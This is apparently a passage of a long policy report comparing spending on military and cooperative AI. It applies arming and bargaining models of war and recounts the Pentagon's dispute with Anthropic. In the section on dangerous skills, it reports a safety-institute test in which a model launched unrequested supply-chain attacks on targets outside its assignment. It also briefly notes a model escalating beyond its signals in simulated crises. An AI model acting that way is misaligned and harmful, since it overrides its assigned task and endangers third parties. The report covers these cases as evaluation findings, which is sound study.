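| Low | $54.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $235 million | 230 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Middle | $74.2 billion | $6.2 billion | $33 million | 2,200 to 1 | 190 to 1 |
| High | $124.7 billion | $19.2 billion | $11 million | 11,000 to 1 | 1,700 to 1 |

Using the committees' bills instead of the request divides the low ratio by about 55 and the middle ratio by 12. Part of that difference comes from timing, since the cooperative figures cover one year. Spreading the Drone Dominance money over five years lowers the middle ratio based on the request from 2,200 to about 950.

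The $225.9 million that the autonomy group had in fiscal 2026 is too low to be a serious estimate of military AI spending, because it leaves out Maven and every other military AI programme already running. The broad cooperative total is slightly larger than this figure, so the tilt disappears if no other military money is counted, but that compares one small office with almost every known charitable AI grant.

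The difference in geographic coverage has the opposite effect. The military figures cover only the United States, while the cooperative ones include British money and grants to researchers in several countries. Adding China, Russia, Israel, Ukraine and the rest of Europe would raise the military total, probably by a lot. It would also add some cooperative research missing from these lists, but that spending would have to be very large to match the military increase.

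The world spends 60 to 200 dollars on armed forces for every dollar on peace, and the middle ratio of 190 to 1 is near the top of that range. The comparison is rough because the categories differ, but it suggests that AI budgets may simply reflect how states already divide their money, rather than anything about AI itself that favours conflict.

### Civilian investment

Four American companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a tally in Tom's Hardware. That is nearly six times the Pentagon's entire AI-related request and more than 20,000 times the middle estimate of spending on cooperative AI. The total includes some spending on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI data centres are the main reason it has grown.

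This money pays for capabilities that armies and peacemakers both use. To see how much this matters, let *M* be the money labelled military AI, *K* the money labelled cooperative AI, and *C* civilian investment. Let *a* be the share of civilian investment that ends up improving capabilities that worsen conflict, and *b* the share that ends up improving cooperation. The full ratio is then

(*M* + *aC*) / (*K* + *bC*)

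The table uses $6.2 billion for *M*, $33 million for *K* and $725 billion for *C*. The shares are invented.

| Share that worsens conflict (*a*) | Share that improves cooperation (*b*) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 190 to 1 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 18 to 1 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.95 to 1 |

When the civilian shares are 1% each, a tilt of 190 to 1 shrinks to less than 2 to 1. Halving *C*, to allow for spending unrelated to AI, raises the ratio only to about 2.7 to 1. Because civilian spending is so large, the ratio depends mostly on *a* divided by *b*, and nobody has measured either. Both are also hard to define, because a dollar spent on a dual-use model can count towards both.

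### Cooperation under other labels

Much of the technology that helps people cooperate comes from companies that don't describe it that way, and the $33 million doesn't include it. One example is Meta's translation system, No Language Left Behind, which covers 200 languages and improved average translation quality by 44% over earlier systems, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. People who can't read each other's proposals will struggle to agree, so this system may do more for negotiation than a dozen research grants. The figure also leaves out the software companies sell for drafting contracts and the machine learning relief agencies use to forecast where they will need medical supplies.

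The tilt may therefore be partly an artefact of how spending is labelled. Defence ministries list what they buy in their budgets. Cooperation is usually a side effect of something that customers want for other reasons, so nobody adds up the spending on it.

But defence budgets also leave out civilian spending on the models that armies adapt, so correcting only the figures for cooperation would be as misleading as correcting neither.

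Cooperation among some countries can also be a form of rivalry with others. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA reports that they agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Asked about the agreement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. Because the signatories are cooperating with each other but may worsen relations with China, the agreement's costs could reasonably be counted as spending on either cooperation or conflict.

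### Dangerous skills without military money

Civilian models can also acquire skills useful in conflict without military funding. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported one such case in September 2026. It had placed an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation of computer systems, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the victim gets from a trusted supplier. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the targets were outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web.

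These figures reflect both ability and inclination. A model that could carry out the attack but stuck to its task would count as a failure, so Astra isn't necessarily 4.6 times as capable as Sol. The simulation also ran without the model's filters, which ordinary users can't switch off. Even so, a model that OpenAI built for a mostly civilian market can break into computer networks in a way that would interest any intelligence service. Defenders could use much of the same skill to find weaknesses first.

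Biological and chemical weapons raise a similar concern. The Institute for Economics & Peace notes that leading AI companies have activated their strictest internal safety procedures because their models might make such weapons easier to build. If these risks are real, they come from general improvements in the models' scientific and programming abilities, which customers want for peaceful reasons, so eliminating the Pentagon's drone budget would not reduce them.

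### What a dollar buys

Weapons cost far more than software. An army needs a new one-way drone for every attack, while a translation program costs almost nothing to copy. Spending totals for military projects will therefore look far larger than those for cooperative projects, even if both kinds of project employ equally good programmers.

Comparing software with software removes some of this distortion. The $4.5 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI research and command software is about 140 times the middle estimate for cooperative AI. If Congress granted only a tenth of the request, the ratio would still be about 14 to 1. The price of hardware therefore explains much of the gap in the largest totals, but a substantial gap remains without it.

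Comparing what spending achieves is even harder than comparing the amounts spent. Ryan describes UWIANO, an early-warning network that Kenyan institutions and the UN set up before the country's 2010 constitutional referendum. According to the UN, it identified and prevented nearly 150 violent incidents for less than $1 million. Violence after the 2007 election had cost Kenya about $3.6 billion. The referendum took place without reported violence, though Ryan cautions that there were many reasons for that. If the network made even a small contribution, it was worth far more than it cost, yet its spending would barely show up in a budget comparison.

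More money might also achieve less than its supporters hope. The Cooperative AI Foundation's listed grants used only a fifth of its endowment in about four years, which could mean good projects were scarce. But 150 people applied for the 16 places in its first PhD fellowship programme, so plenty of people wanted to do the work. The foundation may have been cautious with money it couldn't be sure of replacing.

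### The version that survives

Good evidence supports a narrow version of the first part of the 2022 claim, namely that governments and donors put far more money into AI they call military than into AI they call cooperative. Based on the committees' figures, the best rough estimate of the spending ratio is about 200 to 1, though it could be off by a factor of ten or more in either direction. The gap disappears only under implausibly lopsided definitions of the two categories.

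The broader claim, that AI investment as a whole favours capabilities that worsen conflict, remains unproven. It depends on how civilian AI affects conflict and cooperation, which budgets don't measure. It is also closer to what Clarke and Whittlestone wrote, since they compared capabilities by their effects.

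## Theory: why states and companies fund military AI first

If AI budgets mostly follow the way states already divide money between their militaries and peace efforts, the causes are probably older than AI. Political scientists and economists have studied the likely ones for decades, and their theories explain fairly well why a government that fears its neighbours buys weapons before it funds efforts to cooperate with them. These theories don't fully explain why AI companies with mostly civilian customers have also taken on military work.

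### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe, so both arm. Suppose a country buys a thousand drones to guard its border. Its neighbour can't be sure the drones are meant only for defence, because they could easily fly across the border, so it buys drones too as a precaution. The first country now faces a new threat, which seems to confirm its original fear. Both governments have spent money on weapons and neither is safer, even though safety was all they wanted.

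Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when states can't tell weapons meant for attack from weapons meant for defence. Building a fortress alarms the neighbours less than buying tanks does, because a fortress can't be used to invade anyone.

Offensive and defensive military AI seem especially hard to tell apart, because so much depends on software. A photograph of a drone doesn't show whether it will report a target or strike it, and the owner could change that with an update. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers, since similar methods guide drones and help shoot them down.

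### A model of arming

Economists have a simple way to work out how much rivals will spend on arms when they could produce something useful instead. Two states each have resources *R*. Each spends *x* on arms and turns the remaining *R* − *x* into output. An agreement protects a share *c* of that output. The rest goes into a pool, which the states divide according to their relative arms. If they spend *x*₁ and *x*₂, the first state's share of the pool is

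*x*₁ᵐ / (*x*₁ᵐ + *x*₂ᵐ)

The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of arms, or how much an advantage in arms increases a state's share of the pool. A state that outspends its rival two to one gets two-thirds of the pool if *m* is 1 and four-fifths if *m* is 2.

Jack Hirshleifer used this formula in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995). Stergios Skaperdas showed in *Contest Success Functions* (1996) that it follows from a few assumptions, chiefly that the division stays the same if both sides double their arms. The protected share *c* is a simple way of adding cooperation to their set-up.

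The first state's income is

*c*(*R* − *x*₁) + (1 − *c*) × (its share of the pool) × (2*R* − *x*₁ − *x*₂)

An extra unit of arms wins the state a larger share of the pool, but it shrinks the pool and costs the state some protected output. The state stops arming when these effects balance. Since the two states are identical, they settle on the same *x*, and the condition becomes

(1 − *c*) × [*m*(*R* − *x*)/(2*x*) − 1/2] = *c*

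Solving for *x* gives

*x* = *mR* / (*m* + (1 + *c*)/(1 − *c*))

The table gives the share of resources that each state spends on arms.

| Share of output protected | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (*c* = 0) | 50% | 67% |
| Half (*c* = 0.5) | 25% | 40% |

More decisive weapons raise arms spending, and protecting output lowers it. Starting from no protection, an agreement that covered one-third of output would exactly cancel a doubling of decisiveness from 1 to 2. (The formula fails if *m* is greater than (1 + *c*)/*c*, because a state would then do better to disarm completely and live on its protected output. All four cases in the table are well within that limit.)

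Neither state gains an advantage from its arms, because states with equal forces split the pool equally. An example with *R* = 100, *m* = 1 and no protection shows why they arm anyway.

| State A's arms | State B's arms | A's income | B's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| 50 | 25 | 83 | 42 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If A and B each spend 25 on arms, A can gain about 8 by doubling its spending, while B loses 33. B then does better to match A, so both end up spending 50, and neither can cut back alone without losing income.

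Unlike the states in Herz's pure security dilemma, which want only to be safe, the states in this model would also take their neighbour's output. One-sided restraint therefore achieves very little. If B cut its arms from 50 to 25, A's most profitable response would be to cut its own only from 50 to about 46. Real governments that mainly fear attack might reciprocate much more.

The formula also builds in some arming, since even the smallest army takes the whole pool from an unarmed neighbour. Skaperdas used a more general formula in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (1992) and found that conflict is not inevitable even in a single encounter.

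The model also assumes that the states meet only once, so neither can reward restraint or punish cheating later. They are equally rich, their arms never destroy anything, and the agreement costs nothing and is enforced automatically. Nothing in the model is specific to AI. AI would matter only by changing *m* or *c*, and nobody has measured its effect on either. The percentages therefore show the direction of each force's effect, but they don't predict any country's budget.

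### Who pays for cooperation

In the model, protecting half of all output raises each state's income from 50 to 75 when *m* is 1. Suppose this protection required a monitoring system costing 40. The system would be worth building because the two states together would gain 50, but neither would pay for it alone because each would gain only 25. Each would also prefer that the other paid.

Economists call something a public good if many can benefit from it at once and nobody can easily exclude those who didn't pay. A lower risk of war between two states is a public good for both. By contrast, the buyer of a weapon can use it without anyone else's consent and keeps most of the advantage.

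National defence is also a public good, because a citizen who refused to pay for the army would still enjoy its protection. Governments fund it anyway by taxing everyone. But there is no world government to tax states to pay for peace between them, and UN members' compulsory contributions to the Peacebuilding Fund are small.

Some cooperative tools also need every party to take part, not just money. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Hirshleifer imagined an island where each family builds the sea wall along its own land. The lowest stretch determines how much water gets in, so a family gains nothing by building higher than that. Verification is similar. If one country opens its data centres to inspectors and the other refuses, the open country has given away information without becoming safer.

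Caroline Zier leads national security strategy at OpenAI and previously worked at the Pentagon. She urged American negotiators in talks with China to consider what information they could expect in return for what they shared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The public-goods argument is weaker for translation and drafting software. A foreign ministry benefits from understanding its rival's proposals better even if the rival buys no such software, and one good translation model can serve everybody. This may be why civilian companies have built so much of this technology without grants. The public-goods problem should therefore be most serious for inspections, crisis hotlines and other tools that work only if adversaries adopt them together.

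### Why companies sell to armies

A company that wants to sell AI to armed forces can find one customer with an enormous budget. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American AI companies, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. One such contract could be worth about three times the whole budget of ARIA's Scaling Trust programme. Potential buyers of peacemaking tools are mostly small nonprofits, UN offices and foreign ministries, which have little money and different needs.

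Buyers have also seen what the products can do in war. Bego considers Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine a major cause of the renewed interest in defence technology. She says many military planners concluded from it that to succeed, a country must draw on its commercial technology companies as well as its arms manufacturers. Successful mediation is harder to advertise, because when a war is avoided, there is nothing to film and nobody can be sure what prevented it.

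Companies have their own financial reasons to pursue military AI. Bego reports that investors increasingly doubt that spending on the most advanced AI will earn the promised returns, and she thinks strategic competition could put pressure on governments to keep the market from collapsing. For a company facing these doubts, a defence contract is attractive because it brings in revenue and gives the government a stake in the company's survival. Slow procurement and public distrust had limited such deals since the Cold War, but many governments have begun changing their rules to bring in commercial firms.

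Harris and Cho report that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight technology companies, including Google, in its classified systems. *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026), citing the BBC, reports that Google's agreement lets the government use its tools for any lawful purpose except domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". Several scientists and engineers at Google's AI laboratory resigned in protest. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, said that Google's oversight wasn't sufficient for classified work. Military contracts can thus earn a company money but also lead scarce staff to leave.

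### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, rejected a condition that the Pentagon wanted in all its AI contracts. It had been a willing supplier. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting to obtain a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its policy for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

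In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use. He met with the company on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave it three days to agree.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that current AI was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be critical for defence, and said he had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle and argued that where it was legal, the law had not kept up with AI. He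 also said that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two limits had not slowed the armed forces' use of its models.

The Pentagon held that no supplier should decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. In November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made a broader complaint. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC that Anthropic was a risk to the department because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and the department's suppliers develop weapons. The court record lists only two restrictions still in dispute when talks failed. Michael may have been referring to Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms, which are stricter.

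On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results. One law covers the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a military system, while the other covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

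- On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company. She also noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI supplier.
- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the broader law by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks its contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They did not question the company's good intentions.

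On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. According to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026), the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

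Anthropic can still sell to the rest of the government. In October it announced a discounted deal for civilian federal agencies, states and local governments, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. The company's shares began trading in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to CNBC. With so much civilian business, it could evidently afford to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, although it had told the appeals court that the designation might cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A start-up that makes only military drones could hardly refuse its main customer this way.

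The refusal did little to restrain the Pentagon, because other companies were ready to take Anthropic's place. AI companies face a similar problem to the states in the model. If all of them insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have to accept those limits or do without their models, but a company that insists alone mostly loses business to its rivals. Some employees at OpenAI and Google seem to have seen a shared interest. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

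Competition has not eliminated limits on military use, however. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. These limits sound close to what Anthropic wanted. The practical difference may lie in details such as who decides whether a use is allowed, and company summaries are not a reliable source for those details.

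### Are the states simply defending themselves?

Many people in the defence industry don't think spending on military AI is a mistake that needs explaining. Cameron Chell, chief executive of the drone maker Draganfly, told Dennis that it would be naive to assume that America's adversaries were not advancing military AI as fast as possible, and irresponsible not to do the same. Chell has an interest in this conclusion because he sells drones to armed forces, but people without such an interest also find the argument persuasive. Amodei wrote during his dispute with the Pentagon that democracies need AI to defend themselves against autocratic adversaries.

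The contest model is compatible with much of this. Each state in it arms because arming is its best response to the other, so military AI spending can be a rational response to a rival and still leave both sides in the trap. The disagreement is about what the rival would do if it had a credible way out. If China and the United States are building military AI mainly because they fear each other, a limit on both would leave both better off. If one of them has aims it would pursue by force regardless, the other needs its weapons and would be foolish to rely on an agreement. Jervis described these two possibilities in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

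A state's response to offers of mutual limits would be the most informative test of why it arms. A state that arms only because others do should welcome a limit that binds everyone equally, provided it can check that the others comply. Repeated refusals of such an offer would suggest that the state wants an advantage, but a single refusal would prove little, since a government might sincerely doubt that the checks would work.

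Researchers could also study how rivals react to restraint. Congress has so far declined to provide most of what the Pentagon requested for its autonomy group, so they could look for a corresponding slowdown in Chinese purchases. The results would be hard to interpret, because China's records are incomplete and its leaders might reasonably see Congress's decision as a temporary budget dispute. In the contest model, one side's cut also barely changes the other's spending, so a lack of response would not show that the rival was set on aggression.

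What governments buy is weaker evidence of why they fund military AI. A state that mainly fears being attacked should favour defences, and the House committee did give more to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force than to its autonomy group. But good defences can also protect an army while it attacks.

It is also unclear whether programmes respond to changes in the threat or in domestic politics. The Anthropic dispute suggests that rivalry with other countries isn't the whole explanation. The Pentagon cut off a supplier whose model its secretary had praised, and it kept using that model in the war with Iran after talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. If the Pentagon's only aim had been to stay ahead of China, cutting off the supplier would have been a strange choice, unless it thought that the substitutes were nearly as good or that control over suppliers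 would matter more in the long run. The California judge's finding that officials wanted to punish a critic is a simpler explanation for at least part of the decision.

Self-defence is a fairly convincing reason for the United States to buy some military AI, given that its rivals are arming. It is a much less convincing reason to spend so little on verification, because a country that only wanted to be safe would have a strong interest in knowing whether its rivals would accept limits and keep to them.

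## Theory: how military AI changes the likelihood and severity of war

A country can have good reasons to buy military AI and still make war more likely by buying it. Political scientists often analyse such effects with a bargaining model, which treats war as an alternative to making a deal. James Fearon set out the best-known version in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so both would do better to agree to a settlement similar to the war's outcome without fighting. To explain a war, we therefore need to know why the two sides couldn't find a deal that both preferred to fighting, as well as why the attacker expected to gain.

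### The bargaining model

Suppose states A and B are dividing territory worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A would win with probability 0.6, and the war would cost each state 10. Fighting is therefore worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A will accept any deal that gives it at least 50, and B will let A have up to 70, so any split that gives A between 50 and 70 beats fighting for both states.

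If *p* is A's chance of winning, and *a* and *b* are the costs of war to A and B, A's share in an acceptable deal lies between

100*p* − *a* and 100*p* + *b*

The width of this range is the total cost of the war, which here is 20.

Now suppose A secretly develops an AI system and believes its chance of winning is now 0.85. It wants at least 75. B doesn't know about the system and still offers at most 70, so no deal is possible. The prospect of a deadlier war can make peace easier, however. If war would cost each state 20, A would accept 65 and B would offer up to 80.

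| Case | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Cost to each | Possible deals (A's share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No secret weapon | 60% | 60% | 10 | 50 to 70 |
| A has secret AI | 85% | 60% | 10 | None |
| Secret AI, costlier war | 85% | 60% | 20 | 65 to 80 |
| B learns of the AI | 85% | 85% | 10 | 75 to 95 |
| Machines do most of the fighting | 60% | 60% | 2 | 58 to 62 |

When both states are overoptimistic, a deal exists only if the gap between their estimates, multiplied by the value of what they are fighting over, is no larger than the total cost of war. With the secret AI, this product is 25, which is more than 20 but less than 40.

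Fearon assumes that leaders are rational, don't enjoy gambling and can divide whatever is in dispute. He thinks states can usually settle an indivisible issue with money or concessions on other issues, as when the United States bought Alaska from Russia. He also sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear its burdens, though he considers such leaders very important in practice.

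### Secret weapons and doubtful signals

Secrecy widens the gap between the two estimates of *p*. A could try to close it by telling B about its AI, but B would have little reason to believe a claim that A would also make if it were bluffing. Proving the claim might show B how to defeat the AI.

Fearon thinks Japan faced this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately, partly because Japanese intelligence had a much better picture of Russian weaknesses. Japan was willing to compromise, but it couldn't convince the Russians of its strength, and explaining its war plan would have ruined the plan.

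Military AI could make such cases more common. Lindsay (2024) points out in *The More Dismal Science* that many proposed uses depend on speed, stealth and surprise, so a state that reveals them to frighten its rival also helps the rival prepare. A state may not even know how good its own system is. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI capabilities are hard to measure. He writes about war between people and AI systems, but two governments trying to assess each other's AI would have much the same difficulty.

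AI might also expose secrets. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior security officials, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could infer protected information from unprotected sources, and whether it could make important discoveries inside a data centre with little for outsiders to see. The first ability would help rivals agree on who is stronger, but the second would make that harder, and both could arrive together.

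Leaders can also be wrong about *p* for less rational reasons. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that aggressors often start wars because they think a new technology will bring a quick victory. Its examples include Germany's reliance on railways and industry in 1914 and American hopes for precision weapons in Iraq in 2003. The pattern is plausible, but the commentary mostly lists wars that went badly. Showing that new technology makes war more likely would also require counting the times leaders acquired a promising weapon and stayed at peace.

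### Cheaper wars

Machines that replace soldiers lower the cost of war to the side that uses them. If the cost falls from 10 to 2 for both states, the range of deals that both prefer to war shrinks to between 58 and 62. Peace is still possible, but if each state overestimates its chance of winning by just three percentage points, their combined error is worth 6. That exceeds the combined cost of war, which is now 4, so no deal is acceptable to both. Wars may therefore become more frequent, even if fewer soldiers die in each one.

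This holds only if the machines lower the cost of war for both sides. Lindsay notes that AI can also destroy enemy forces more efficiently, which raises the other side's costs. If A's cost fell to 2 while B's rose to 30, the possible deals would range from 58 to 90. War would become less likely, but A could take much more by threatening it. Lindsay also doubts that automated war will cost little in practice, since both sides in Ukraine have used drones in a long war of attrition.

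Sending machines can also create doubt about a state's resolve. In Fearon's model, a state's cost of war includes how much it minds the losses compared with what it could win. An opponent can't tell whether a state uses drones because they work best or because it can't bear casualties. Suppose A thinks B's cost is equally likely to be 10 or 45. If A demands 70 out of 100, B will agree in either case. If A demands all 100, B gives in if its cost is 45 and fights if its cost is 10. War is worth 50 to A, so demanding everything gets A an average of 75. That is more than the 70 it could get peacefully, so A does better by demanding everything, although this creates a 50% chance of war.

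In *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study group's white paper, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) argue more hopefully that autonomous weapons make threats more credible because a state can carry them out cheaply, without a large mobilisation. But for Fearon, costly steps such as mobilisation are informative because a bluffing state might not take them. Both arguments can be right, since drones make a threat of limited strikes easier to believe but give little evidence of whether the state would keep fighting if the war became expensive. Letting software handle signalling could add to the confusion. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Anthropic's Claude often went further than it had signalled.

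When it is unclear who launched an attack, the attacker may escape retaliation, which lowers its expected cost of war. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* lists unclear attribution among the ways AI could encourage aggression. If hiding its role cut A's expected cost from 10 to 3, A would want at least 57 instead of 50. This probably matters more for sabotage and cyberattacks than for conquest, since a state can't hold territory anonymously. A victim that blamed the wrong country could also draw an uninvolved state into the war.

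AI can also raise the value of what states are fighting over. Lindsay gives the example of Taiwan, whose chip factories may make the island more important to the United States. If the prize is worth 100, a gap of ten percentage points is worth 10, so a total war cost of 20 still leaves room for a deal. If the prize is worth 300 and the costs stay the same, the gap is worth 30, which exceeds the cost of war and leaves no room for a deal.

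### Striking first

Two rivals may agree about their relative strength and still be unable to keep the peace if each would do much better by attacking first. Fearon compares them to gunslingers who would each rather leave the other alone than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot.

In the model, A's chance of winning now depends on who attacks. Suppose it is 75% if A strikes first and 50% if B does, and war costs each state 10. A will attack unless it gets at least 65, but B will attack if A gets more than 60, so no deal satisfies both. In general, a deal that neither side has a reason to break exists only if the difference between A's two chances of winning, times the value of the prize, is no greater than the total cost of war. Here the difference is worth 25, and the total cost is 20.

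Clarke and Whittlestone suggest that AI could create an advantage to striking first, for example through cyberattacks on an opponent's nuclear command system. Owners of valuable but vulnerable military AI could also be tempted to use it before they lose it. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to cause a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 apparently believed strongly in this advantage, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until that summer, and it became a concern only late in the crisis. Fearon thinks the advantage mainly makes other problems worse by leaving the two sides fewer deals to choose from.

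A small change could matter most with nuclear weapons. Retaliation normally makes nuclear war devastating for both sides, so they both prefer a very wide range of deals to fighting. A state that thought it could destroy its rival's weapons in one attack would expect to suffer much less damage. The rival, knowing this, might launch early in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons.

Submarines are hard to find, which protects them against such an attack. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, which would bring a century of progress at today's rate by 2040. Rivals might then be able to locate US submarines decades before the United States planned to retire them. The tenfold figure is an illustration, and research on hiding submarines could accelerate too. But navies replace submarines slowly, so even a temporary lead for detection could last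 through several crises.

### Faster decisions

Speed affects whether leaders have time to find an available deal and whether fighting starts by their choice, although it doesn't change any term in the basic formula. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of automated border patrols that accidentally start firing at each other. Mishra and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on AI in decisions could cause unintended clashes and leave diplomats less time to contain them.

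Every war in Fearon's model begins with a deliberate choice, so we can't use his formula to estimate how often accidents of this kind would happen. Even a range of acceptable deals from 10 to 90 wouldn't stop two missile batteries from exchanging fire before either government knew about it.

Faster analysis could have the opposite effect if armed forces used the time saved for human judgement. A commander who gets a reliable assessment in two minutes instead of twenty has eighteen more minutes to think. But competition tempts states to act sooner instead, because a state that waits may lose to one that doesn't. The benefit of faster analysis therefore depends on how much a state gains by striking first.

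### When power is shifting

A commitment problem arises when rival states can't make promises that each will still have reason to keep later. It can cause war even when both states agree exactly on their present and future strength.

In a simplified version of Fearon's argument, two states have 100 to divide in each of two decades. If they fight now, each loses 10 and the winner keeps everything in both decades. State A has a 30% chance of winning now but will have a 90% chance in the second decade because of its AI programme.

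If B attacks now, it expects 70% of 200, minus 10, which is 130. If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole 100 now. A will be able to take everything in the second decade, because B would gain nothing by fighting then. Waiting is therefore worth at most 100 to B, so B attacks.

| Shift in A's chance of winning | B attacks now | The most B can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 130 | 140 |
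| 30% to 90% | 130 | 100 |

The war is still wasteful. A expects only 50 from it, so both states would prefer a deal that gave B 140 and A 60 over the two decades. But A would have to promise to leave B 40 in the second decade, when A could take that 40 without a fight, and B has no reason to believe the promise. As Fearon stresses, the weakening state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack.

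The smaller shift stays peaceful partly because the example stops after two decades. Fearon's full model continues forever. If the prize in each period is worth 1, A's chance rises once from *p*₁ to *p*₂, and *δ* (between 0 and 1) is how much the states value the next period relative to the present one, then B attacks when

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *b*(1 − *δ*)²

When *δ* is close to 1, the right-hand side is close to zero, because a single war does little harm compared with a permanent loss of bargaining power. Leaders therefore have more reason to attack if they expect AI to shift the balance of power permanently than if they expect the advantage to fade.

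Pruet and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a race for advanced AI. If AI capabilities improve gradually as countries spend more, the country that is behind has little reason to attack. If capabilities jump and bring decisive power, that country may prefer to strike before the jump. An intermediate case is AI that is extraordinary in a few areas, such as cyberattack, and ordinary in others. They suggest that a jump could come from better planning, because a side that can reliably see slightly further ahead can set traps its opponent doesn't notice. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, describes the commitment problem as especially worrying in the period before one state develops superintelligence.

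There are reasons to doubt this argument. The weaker state would have to recognise the critical moment in advance, even though AI developers disagree about how fast capabilities will improve. It would also have to believe that an attack could stop the programme, but bombing data centres might only delay it. A nuclear-armed target could also retaliate. In the two-decade example, if the risk of retaliation raised the cost of war from 10 to 50, B's gain from attacking would fall to 90, and B would be willing to wait if A conceded enough in the first decade.

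The stronger state could also try to make its promises believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly commit not to dominate its adversaries if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. Persuading an adversary that was sure the United States would dominate it would be hard and might require technical breakthroughs. But the paper considers it more realistic that adversaries would be unsure of this, in which case modest reassurance might keep the danger below the level at which they would attack.

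Fearon offers an older solution, in which a rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers did this when one of them gained territory and compensated the others. Sharing chips or access to models might be a modern equivalent, though it would help arm a rival.

### Attack and defence as spending grows

AI could also make it easier to attack or to defend. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe find that when both sides increase their effort together, the growth can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

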